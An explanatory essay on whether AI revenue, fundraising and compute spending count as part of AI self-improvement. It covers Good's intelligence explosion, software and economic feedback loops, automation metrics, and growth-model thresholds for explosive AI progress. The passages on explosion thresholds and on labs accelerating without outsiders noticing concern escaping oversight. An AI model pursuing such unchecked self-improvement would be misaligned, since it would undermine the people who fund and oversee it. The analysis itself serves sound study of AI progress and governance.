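# Revenue, fundraising and capital spending in the AI self-improvement loop

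## How AI revenue turns into better AI, and why the boundary matters

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large AI models and sell access to them. They use this revenue, along with money from investors and lenders, to pay for the computing power they need to develop the next models. If those models are better, more people buy access, and the companies have more to spend on the models after that. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round.

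AI research and development (R&D) is the work of finding better methods, testing them in experiments and training new models. AI systems now do part of this work, and claims about how much they do, or automation claims, have become common. The need for money complicates these claims, because large-scale R&D requires a great deal of computing power that somebody has to pay for. A laboratory could hand all of its coding and experiments to AI while its finance department carried on as before. Whether AI research would then be fully automated depends on whether funding the research counts as part of it.

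### The circle, step by step

An AI company turns a trained model into products: a chat service for the public, tools for programmers, and an interface through which other firms can build the model into their own software. Some users pay by subscription or by use, and the company may also earn money from those who pay nothing. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* lists subscriptions, advertising and commerce aimed at free users, and sales to developers among OpenAI's sources of revenue.

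The company then adds money from outside by selling shares to investors or borrowing from lenders. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that investors' expectations finance most of what AI laboratories spend, and current revenue finances a smaller part.

Much of the combined sum goes on compute, the computing power used to train AI models, run experiments and serve users. A company can build its own data centres. The chips, buildings and power equipment are long-lived assets, so spending on them is capital expenditure. Or it can rent from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that builds very large data centres and rents them out. The industry often measures compute by the electricity the machines draw. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025.

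The lab's managers then divide the compute between serving and research. Serving compute is used to answer users, both paying and free. Research compute is used to develop models, and only a little of it may go into training the released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. A newer use of research compute is running AI models that do research work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share may still be modest if it started out tiny.

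This can produce a better model in two ways. The company can train with more compute, or its research can raise algorithmic efficiency, so that a given level of capability takes less training compute than before. Usually it does both. The new model becomes a product, and the cycle repeats.

Adoption also contributes to better AI without going through revenue, because people who use a model generate data that helps train its successor. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists "real-world feedback" alongside revenue among what the company gains as more people adopt its models.

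### Where people decide

People take decisions at four places around the circle, and at each of them the money can stop.

A more capable model earns nothing extra if customers are content with the old one, or if a rival sells something as good for less. Even delighted customers may pay only a fraction of what the product is worth to them. Cunningham and colleagues cite choice experiments that asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was well above the companies' revenue.

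Investors and lenders decide whether to fund a company based on what it may earn years from now, so their money can arrive long before the revenue that would justify it. Funding can also stop while revenue is still rising.

Boards and senior executives must approve capital expenditure, either at the laboratory or at the hyperscaler that builds for it. They have to commit to a data centre before they know who will use it. Business Chief's *Open AI CFO* quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as saying that compute takes "foresight, commitment and the balance sheet to support it".

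Managers who allocate compute have to divide chips between serving paying customers, which earns money this month, and running experiments, which may earn far more in two years, or nothing. Putting every chip into serving would leave the company without a better model, while putting every chip into research would leave it with nothing to sell in the meantime.

### An explosion without a budget

The classic argument about self-improving AI doesn't involve any of these people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow,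 leaving human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to make another invention.

Good considered cost as a property of the machine. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with a baby's latent intelligence might cost many times as much, and spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could then teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Somebody would still have to buy that new machine, but Good doesn't discuss who would, or why they would keep buying, in either version of the argument.

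In the software feedback loop, the modern form of Good's idea, AI improves AI methods and the better methods yield better AI, while the stock of compute stays fixed. Todd's primer for general readers, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, reduces this to whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If so, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, whose work brings the next doubling. The laboratory needs no new money beyond the cost of running the machines it already has.

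In the economic feedback loop, better AI raises revenue or output, which pays for more compute, which yields better AI. Todd imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker, so it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner would want more such chips. Twice as many chips could run twice as many copies of the model and also train a smarter one, so revenue might double or more.

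Todd calls part of this reasoning naive, and it does assume that somebody wants to hire all the extra copies. He says that if AI stays without robot bodies, an additional chip eventually earns less than it costs to make. He still considers the evidence stronger for the chip loop than for the algorithmic one. But the chip loop would be slower, as he allows five to 20 years for the loops outside software and a few months for the software loop.

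### How much comes back round

Most technologies arguably have a loop like this, so its strength matters more than its existence. Economists measure the strength of each step with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another when everything else stays the same.

In an invented example, a 1% improvement in a company's model raises its revenue by 2%, so the elasticity of revenue to capability is 2. For each 1% of extra revenue, the company and its backers raise spending on compute by 0.5%, so the elasticity of compute spending to revenue, or the financing response, is 0.5. At unchanged prices, 1% more compute makes the next model 0.3% better. A 1% improvement therefore raises revenue by 2% and compute by 1%, which makes the next model 0.3% better than it would otherwise have been. That 0.3 is the product of the three elasticities (2 × 0.5 ×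 0.3).

The second trip adds 0.09% and the third about 0.03%, and the original 1% eventually becomes roughly 1.4%. The money has improved the AI by a useful amount without starting self-sustaining growth. With a product above 1, each trip would add more than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues base their models of AI progress on this kind of multiplication of the steps in each loop. They also use it to answer Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, arguing that machines can design better machines without an explosion if each new idea is harder to find than the last or if some step runs short of an input.

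The financing response is how much more compute a company buys when its revenue rises. Unlike the other two numbers in the example, it depends on investor confidence, loan terms and the board's willingness to take risks, whereas how much a model improves with more compute depends largely on the technology. If investors became more cautious and the response fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the product of the three numbers would fall from 0.3 to 0.06, even though the research was as good as before.

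### Cause, classification and control

Discussions of money and self-improving AI tend to conflate three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether the loop from AI revenue to better AI speeds up AI progress. The second is whether that loop, or any part of it outside the lab, counts as research and development. The third is whether AI or a person makes the decisions in it.

There is little doubt that revenue helps pay for better AI, but the size of the effect is open to dispute and hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that a firm whose AI improves can already afford more chips and data as it grows. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, presents OpenAI's revenue as tracking its compute and writes near the end that "Revenue funds the next leap". Neowin read the post as an effort to reassure investors. The pattern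 Friar describes would appear whichever way the causation ran, because more compute lets OpenAI serve more customers and more revenue lets it rent more compute. A large investment could also increase both. Todd's figures leave the same uncertainty about causation. They show compute at the leading AI companies growing three to four times a year and revenue growing four to five times.

Revenue may be necessary for AI progress without counting as part of AI self-improvement, just as a laboratory needs electricity but nobody counts the power station among its researchers. Some of the disagreement is over words. Two of the nine economists, writing for METR, a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, report that people use "recursive self-improvement" in conflicting ways. Some people apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of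 models. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others require the whole process to be autonomous. The loop between revenue and compute easily meets the loosest definition, but it doesn't meet the strictest as long as people approve the spending. The economists stopped using the phrase as a technical term and focused on the strength of the feedback, which researchers can at least try to measure.

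Whether fundraising counts as part of AI R&D is a separate question from who controls it, since reclassifying it would not change who does it. A person's name on a contract proves little about who made the decision, because a manager may be signing whatever a software system recommended. Evidence that revenue speeds up AI progress is not evidence that AI now runs its own research programme and budget, though calling revenue "part of AI research" can make the first claim seem to support the second.

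### A laboratory that cannot pay its own way

At a hypothetical laboratory called Larkfield, AI agents do all the research. They choose the questions, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and train the next model. The forty people still on the staff raise all the money Larkfield spends by closing sales, courting investors and negotiating loans. They also sign the contracts for data centres.

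One reader calls Larkfield's R&D fully automated because AI now does every task the research department used to do, and the fundraisers were never part of that department. Another reader disagrees because Larkfield keeps producing better AI only as long as forty people keep persuading others to pay for it. If those forty people resigned, the bills would go unpaid and the research would stop.

These two could agree on every fact about Larkfield, including how fast its models improve, and the word "automated" would still mislead somebody. An official who read "fully automated" in a press release might wrongly conclude that nobody could slow the laboratory down by withholding money, while one who read "not fully automated" might wrongly assume that human scientists set the pace.

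The boundary also determines what counts as an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without growth in any input from outside the loop. Suppose Larkfield's progress speeds up over three years in which its compute doubles every year. If money is outside the loop, the new compute is an outside input and the speed-up does not qualify. If money is inside the loop and sales of Larkfield's own models pay for every chip, it might qualify. Investors' money is hard to classify in either case, because investors pay today for what they expect the models to earn later.

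How much this matters in practice depends on Todd's question about doubling. If better algorithms alone can keep progress accelerating on the chips Larkfield already has, the fundraisers only need to cover running costs. Otherwise, Larkfield's AI researchers will eventually have to wait for hardware, and the people who pay for that hardware will determine how fast progress continues.

There are three main positions on whether money counts as part of AI R&D. In the first, money is outside AI R&D because it is a condition of the work, like electricity, and a claim about automation concerns only the research. In the second, money is inside because revenue is one of the ways better AI produces better AI, so an account of self-improvement that omits it is incomplete. In the third, money is an input that people control. It drives progress as surely as chips do, but it arrives only when customers,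 investors, boards and managers decide to provide it.

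## The case for leaving money outside AI research and development

Research is the work of finding improvements, which involves thinking of a change to a model, testing it and working out whether it helped. People who leave money outside AI R&D take claims about automation to be about who does this work. A bigger budget lets a laboratory do more research, but the budget is not part of the research itself.

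At Larkfield, the invented laboratory where AI agents do all the research and forty people raise the money, twice the budget would pay for roughly twice as many experiments. With half the budget, the agents would do the same kind of work on a smaller scale. They would still choose, run and interpret every experiment in both cases, so on this view Larkfield's research is fully automated whatever its budget.

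### Physics and its grant office

People don't usually count a grant office as part of physics, even though many physicists would have to stop work without one. If a government closed the office and a rich donor paid for the same detectors, the physicists would make the same measurements. Likewise, a chip bought with subscription revenue runs an experiment as well as one bought with a loan.

Funding is harder to separate from research when the people who hand out the money also judge the science. A panel that ranks forty physics proposals is deciding which experiments are worth doing, which takes a physicist's judgement. A manager at an AI laboratory who gives half the chips to one team is making a similar choice, even if it looks like budgeting. It is probably most sensible to count dividing up what the laboratory already has as part of directing research, but not persuading a bank or a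 customer to provide more.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a case where researchers shifted chips from one class of models to others while the total number in use hardly changed. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its new Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

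### What a fixed stock of chips shows

Leaving money out also makes it easier to measure what AI contributes. Suppose AI agents find methods that halve the compute needed to train a given model, and in the same year the laboratory triples its compute. It can now train models that would have taken six times last year's compute with last year's methods. The agents contributed only a factor of two, and the remaining factor of three came from buying more compute.

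In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. Either change could produce more experiments, so the count alone isn't enough to determine how much Codex contributed.

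Eth and Davidson (2025) hold hardware constant in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They define "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA, as systems that can fully automate all tasks involved in AI R&D. They explain that such systems could substitute for any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art.

The words "remote" and "R&D" both narrow this definition. An AI system could qualify even if it couldn't install a server, because that job isn't remote. It could also qualify if it couldn't sell a subscription, negotiate a loan or sign for a data centre, because those aren't R&D jobs. Larkfield's agents would therefore meet the definition even if all forty fundraisers kept their jobs.

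Eth and Davidson trace AI progress to two sources, more compute and better software. They say developers can get more compute by spending more or by waiting for hardware researchers to deliver more compute per dollar. Their diagram shows hardware spending as a cause of AI progress, on a separate path from software R&D. They then remove the hardware path and ask whether software improvements could keep accelerating without it, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

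They don't expect hardware to stay constant in reality, but they hold it constant in their analysis to isolate the effect of the factor they are studying. If hardware keeps growing, they say, an intelligence explosion may be even more likely than the analysis implies.

A fixed stock of chips wouldn't necessarily mean a small research staff. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after ASARA arrives, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. They treat the limit on how many experiments the chips could run at once as a major obstacle, but better algorithms could reduce the computing power each experiment needs. They cite an OpenAI finding that image-recognition systems in 2017 needed one eighteenth as much computing power to run as 2012 systems with similar performance.

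This matters for safety as well as measurement. A laboratory that could speed up its progress using the chips it already had wouldn't need a lender's approval or a new data centre that outsiders might notice. Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on amounts of computing power would then quickly go out of date. Officials who don't call the research automated until AI has also taken over fundraising might wait too long.

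### Where a wider boundary would stop

Fundraising doesn't count as part of AI research just because the research would stop without it. The research would also stop without power companies, chip factories, courts that enforce supply contracts, and customers, who need incomes or businesses of their own. If everything the research needs counted as part of it, AI R&D would include most of the economy, and nobody could call it automated until AI had taken over most of the economy too.

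A wider boundary could stop at the laboratory's own payroll, which would bring in the forty fundraisers and leave out the power company. But whether a laboratory counted as fully automated would then depend on who owned it. If a large technology company bought Larkfield and paid its bills from central funds, Larkfield would no longer need the forty fundraisers. It would count as "fully automated" even though its AI systems were doing nothing they hadn't done before the purchase.

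People may still reasonably want to know how much human labour an AI laboratory depends on, and a separate metric can measure that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a footnote, the "network-adjusted capital share", which it takes from work by Trammell and calls a broader variant of one of its own metrics. It would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. Together, the two metrics could show that AI did nearly all the research at a laboratory while thousands of people still kept it supplied.

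### Which feedback loops people list

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers much of the AI supply chain but does not include finance. The paper, from the research group that also published Eth and Davidson's report, separates the ways AI could improve AI by what the AI works on. In the software feedback loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training techniques. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leads to better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and even mine the raw materials, which leads to more chips.

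| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips, many months | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

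Forethought calls these numbers very rough. Each percentage is for one loop alone, assumes AI has taken over the work, and leaves aside human obstacles such as regulation. The chance rises to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and to about 90% for all three loops. The last column refers to effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently software uses it.

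The percentages depend on whether doubling a loop's inputs at least doubles its output, the same test that Todd applies to algorithms. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The odds are even because this range allows for both strong acceleration and none. For chips, the historical figure is about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs. Forethought expects the figure to be lower when it counts only the thinking that goes into research, and as the technology gets closer to physical limits, but still probably above one.

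The case for the production loop is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve the design a little, output more than doubles. In this argument, Forethought sets aside resource constraints and leaves out the step of ordering and paying for the extra chips.

In an appendix, Forethought calls its choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and shows how to split them further. One could separate the initial training of a model from later enhancements, or Nvidia's chip designs from ASML's slower work on the machines that print them. Basic materials science or the final assembly of a factory could also be treated separately. The list doesn't include finance, so a metallurgist on another continent could be inside one of the loops while the laboratory's finance chief is outside all of them. That makes sense if the loops are defined by technical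 and physical work rather than by closeness to the laboratory.

Forethought's loops only partly support the case for leaving money out, though. Forethought set out to describe how AI's work could feed back into AI, not to define research. Its production loop includes mining and factory construction, which hardly anyone would call R&D. That loop also ends in more chips, which laboratories now buy. Leaving finance out is harder to justify there than in the software loop, where the chips are already in place.

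### What the task lists include

Lists of AI R&D tasks offer a more direct test, because writing one requires deciding what belongs. Chan and colleagues define AI R&D as the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, including safety research. Taken literally, this might cover a sales call that pays for a training run. But they name only four kinds of activity: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running experiments, and analysing the results. Design includes writing code and collecting data, and running experiments includes watching a large training run for signs of failure.

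Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has only two categories of work, engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them and choosing what to try next.

The most detailed attempt to list the tasks in AI R&D is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch AI modelled its list on a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. It sorted more than sixty tasks into six categories and rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. OpenAI used the six categories to classify the output of its own coding agents, under the names Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

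The four activities, Anthropic's two categories and the descriptions of Epoch's six do not mention raising money or buying compute. "Decide" comes closest to budgeting, since OpenAI's summary of it includes "where to allocate". That phrase easily covers dividing chips among projects, but it would be a stretch to apply it to seeking bank financing.

Epoch's "Run" category includes keeping large clusters of chips healthy and well used, and keeping the service to users stable. A stable service helps the company earn its current revenue, so Epoch counts at least some work that brings in money, provided that the work is technical. In practice, its boundary seems to separate engineers from business staff more than research from revenue-earning work.

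Epoch calls its list a first attempt and asks readers to point out missing tasks. It wants the list partly to help predict an intelligence explosion, and it admits that a good metric would require knowing which tasks AI must automate to start one. If progress turned out to depend on closing the next funding round, there would be some reason to add fundraising to the list.

### What the measurements count

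Anthropic's figures separate technical work from everything else. In May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a recent Claude model as without any AI.

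Anthropic mentions money as a cost in its account of one experiment. It gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic mentions both as limits on the result. People also supplied the $18,000, but Anthropic doesn't list that as a limit, just as a chemist wouldn't list the price of glassware as a limit on a finding.

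OpenAI uses money to measure how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay. Across the research organisation, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents but gives little indication of how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the comparison excludes finance staff unless they belong to that organisation.

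Even with finance left out, full automation is not easy to claim. According to OpenAI, people still choose what its research should focus on and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had stepped in at least once in more than half the cases. All of this human work falls within R&D as the laboratories describe it.

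Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation, none of which measures fundraising or revenue. They tell companies to leave business, operational, marketing and legal staff out of the count of researchers. They mostly treat funding as something that might distort the metrics and needs to be separated from what they want to measure. They warn that headcount could change with funding cycles, and that the balance between serving customers and running AI for internal research could depend heavily on markets and investor demands.

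Two of the metrics come close to measuring control over resources. One measures how much AI took part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or allocating compute across teams. The other records which actions AI may take without human approval, and starting a training run is one of the examples. An agent with that permission could spend a lot of money in an afternoon, but the money would come from a budget that people had already secured.

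Another metric, the capital share of AI R&D spending, is the cost of compute used for R&D as a percentage of all R&D spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on research staff and everything else, a share of 60%. If AI takes over enough work to cut the $40 million to $20 million, the share rises to 75% ($60 million of $80 million). But the share also rises to 75% if the laboratory keeps all its staff and doubles its compute spending ($120 million of $160 million). AI has replaced work only in the first case. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest reading the figure alongside data on how the laboratory uses its compute.

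They expect the capital share to be easy to calculate, because companies already record R&D spending for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of R&D could make the figures comparable. Chips might complicate this slightly. A laboratory that rents its compute gets a bill for the period, but one that buys chips has to decide how much of the price to assign to each year of use. If the chips also serve customers, it has to divide each year's cost between R&D and customer use. Either way, the formula includes the cost of the compute, regardless of whether the money came from customers, shareholders or a bank.

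*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judges existing evidence insufficient for measuring automated AI R&D and says access to it depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Measuring finance as well would require still more information that companies prefer to keep private.

### A large cause that isn't research

The main objection to leaving money out is that compute has driven much of AI progress. Eth and Davidson themselves describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2, apart from various tweaks and much more training data. GPT-2 largely babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation, translate between languages and write working code. If a larger budget can do that much, it seems perverse to leave it out of an explanation of how AI improves.

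The objection gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Money would matter most in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors and people are least involved. The pace of progress in that scenario depends entirely on how much compute is available or how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

One argument for leaving money outside AI research and development is that something can be a large cause of progress without being part of research. A drug company with a best-selling heart medicine can afford more chemists and bigger trials. Its sales force may contribute more to the next medicine than any single chemist, but selling medicine is still a different job from developing it. This example is closer to AI than the usual comparison with electricity, because in both industries successful research brings in money for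 more research.

Some of what people credit to compute should be credited to research. Somebody had to judge that a much larger language model was worth training, and engineers had to get it to train. Those tasks fit comfortably into the categories that Anthropic and Epoch use, and an automation claim should cover them, but paying for the training is a separate job.

I think the reply works for the question of who does the research. But it makes the answer less informative, because a laboratory could have fully automated research and so few chips that it discovers almost nothing. Many people who read that AI now does all of a company's research will expect faster progress, though the claim alone is no reason to expect it. The claim also doesn't show whether the progress can pay for itself. An analyst who left the sales force out of an account of the drug company could describe its chemistry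 well, but would have trouble explaining why the research budget kept growing.

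## The case for counting money as part of the loop

Holding compute fixed shows what AI researchers could achieve with the chips they already have. But if better AI reliably brings in the money for more chips, and more chips reliably make better AI, a model with a fixed stock of chips leaves out part of the loop. It is like a savings forecast that assumes the owner withdraws the interest every year. Even with the right interest rate, the forecast will be far too low if the owner leaves the interest in the account.

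Supporters of this position argue that revenue is part of the loop because it pays for the chips that AI agents use for research, even if selling isn't itself research. Suppose Larkfield's AI agents make its model noticeably more useful. If its stock of chips is fixed, research benefits only because slightly better agents now look for the next improvement. If customers also pay Larkfield more, it can rent more chips next year and run more of these agents. An analyst who ignored revenue could therefore misjudge where Larkfield will be in five years, even after describing the agents' work accurately.

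Leaving money out of the loop can mislead mainly when an analysis finds that research would slow down on a fixed stock of chips, because research might not slow down at a laboratory whose stock grows whenever its models improve. If research would accelerate even on a fixed stock, a growing stock should only help, as Eth and Davidson say of their own analysis.

### A chip that pays for more chips

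The simplest version of the argument uses Todd's example of a chip that costs $2 an hour. If the chip earns $20 an hour doing a knowledge worker's job, its owner can spend $2 of that to keep it running and the other $18 to run nine more chips for an hour. A consultant who earns ten times her living costs also has a surplus, but she can't use it to copy herself.

Competition between digital workers should bring the price of their work down. But at $4 an hour, the chip would still pay for itself and a second chip, so the owner would have a reason to keep expanding until the price came close to $2.

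Todd points out that in the ordinary economy, people can reinvest higher output in machines and buildings but can't use it to add workers. A factory twice the size with the same workforce doesn't produce twice as much. If a firm can also buy workers, in the form of chips or robots, doubling everything should roughly double output. Todd cites modelling by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each make the economy grow 30% a year.

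The money can also lead to better chips. Todd's figures show that investment in semiconductor research rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. This is close to the five doublings per doubling of research that Forethought cites. But a laboratory that buys chips pays for that research only indirectly, through the price.

Todd contrasts this loop with electric light, which changed daily life without starting a similar loop. Once people had enough lamps, they stopped buying more. The same could happen with AI if it becomes very good at a few things, such as mathematics and coding, but leaves most of the economy unchanged. Todd's argument therefore depends on a chip that can replace a worker in a wide range of jobs. He assumes that such a chip will exist and doesn't try to estimate when.

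Recent accounts from Anthropic partly fit the example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* takes its figures from the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in April to June 2026 was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were 300% higher. The revenue growth can't all be attributed to extra chips, because customers may have been paying for better methods or new products. Still, if more compute had stopped bringing in more revenue, the figures would probably look very different.

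### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell investors

OpenAI has described the loop in public several times. In January 2026, Friar, its finance chief, called it "a flywheel across compute, frontier research, products, and monetization". She put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. These are the company's own figures, with recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

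Friar also wrote that more compute during those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. This claim matters more to the argument than the matching growth curves because it is about cause and effect. If a shortage of chips was holding back sales, spending more on chips should increase them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports a similar claim in Anthropic's prospectus, that customer demand has consistently exceeded the company's available compute. Both companies were addressing potential investors or lenders, which gave them a strong incentive to say that more capital would have increased revenue.

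In September, Friar (2026) repeated in *The Work Now Within Reach* that revenue from growing use pays for research and infrastructure. She also gave an example of AI strengthening the loop without producing a new model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves customers, which cut serving costs by 20%. If that saving applied to all of its serving costs, OpenAI could handle 25% more work for the same money, or spend the savings on research.

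Such gains don't always turn into revenue. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, so customers have to use five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue. If they use ten times as much, the price cut strengthens the loop. If they use only twice as much, customers keep most of the benefit and OpenAI has less to spend on chips.

Anthropic's plans seem to depend on the loop even more openly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Investors who buy shares on that basis are paying for AI that improves AI, and their money helps buy the chips it will run on. This shows that the company and its backers treat money and self-improvement as parts of one plan,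 though not that the plan will work.

### Why machines can do what population growth no longer does

Todd's chip shows how money could feed back into AI, but working out whether each round would be bigger than the last requires a growth model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. It identifies when growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

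Their model is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which technology improves through research but new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs more and more research effort. For much of history, higher output helped supply that effort by supporting a larger population, which produced more ideas. Todd says this stopped about a century ago, when population stopped growing in line with the economy.

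Higher output no longer raises the human population, but it does pay for more machines. Those machines barely speed up research while people do nearly all of it. If machines can do research themselves, higher output adds researchers again, which creates an economic feedback loop where almost none existed.

The ordinary economy is far from explosive growth. Each time technology improves by 1%, research effort has to rise by about 3.1% to keep technology growing at the same rate. Labour's share in producing output is about 0.6, and the share of machines and other capital in research is about 0.1.

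Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises, some of it goes into new machines, and these raise output further. With the same number of workers, output and the stock of machines both end up about 1.7% higher (1 divided by 0.6). Because machines contribute only a tenth of research, research effort rises by about 0.17%. It would have to rise by 3.1% to keep technology improving at the same pace, so the loop supplies about a nineteenth of the required increase.

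If we multiply both sides by 0.6, the machines' share of research, which is 0.1, would have to exceed 3.1 × 0.6, or about 1.9, for an explosion to occur. Automation narrows the gap from both sides by giving machines more of the research and making human labour less important in production.

### The explosion condition and its thresholds

When several technologies improve one another, a single comparison is no longer enough. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the general condition that Davidson and colleagues derive. It uses a grid with a row and a column for each thing that accumulates, such as algorithms or chips. Each entry gives the percentage change in the rate of additions to one stock when another stock is 1% larger. The grid's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly all the stocks reinforce one another. If it is above 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs.

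A simplified version reproduces the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report. It takes the population as constant and assumes that the same share of output always goes into machines:

s + 5h + g + 0.54o > 1

Each letter is the share of one type of work that AI has taken over, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it:

- s is software research.
- h is research on chips and other hardware.
- g is the work of producing goods and services.
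- o is all other research.

The left-hand side is the further percentage increase in AI labour that an initial 1% increase produces. AI labour means the total work that AI can do, which depends on the number and quality of chips and the efficiency of the software. If the further increase is more than 1%, each round is bigger than the last.

Software research has a return of about 1, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient. If AI does all the software research (s = 1), 1% more AI labour adds another 1% to AI labour through better software. Hardware research has a return of about 5, so AI needs to do only a fifth of it to add the same amount.

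The terms g and 0.54o account for money and together form the economic loop. When AI helps produce goods and services, 1% more AI labour leads to g% more output, and so g% more chips. Other research also raises output, but ideas there get harder to find much faster. Its return is 1/3.1, or about 0.32. Dividing by 0.6, to include the output from the extra machines, gives the 0.54.

| Where AI takes over work | What 1% more AI labour brings back | Share needed for an explosion |
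|---|---|---|
| All sectors equally | About 7.5% × the share | About 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6% × the share | About 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5% × the share | 20% |
| Software research only | 1% × the share | Borderline even at 100% |

Only the first row includes growing output. The extra loops make a fairly modest difference, lowering the threshold from about 17% to about 13%. The hardware rows also need a budget, since better chip designs do nothing for AI until somebody buys the chips, but that budget can stay the same from year to year because each dollar buys more computing power.

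The economic loop would matter more if hardware became harder to improve. With a hardware return of 2 instead of 5, the threshold would be 33% for software and hardware research and 22% for all sectors. Money would also matter a great deal if AI could automate only software research. The software loop is close to its threshold on its own, so even a weak economic loop would push it past.

AI writes most of the code at some laboratories, but this does not mean it has passed these thresholds. Writing code is only part of software research, and automating all of software research would bring the model only to the borderline. The 13% threshold applies to every sector at once, from chip design to construction. Within that 13%, machines would have to do the work in place of people, so a tool that makes an engineer somewhat faster counts for much less than it might appear.

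Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which a singularity follows within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. A singularity here is a mathematical result in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Physical limits would stop a real economy long before that, so the result is best read as very fast growth whose end the model can't describe.

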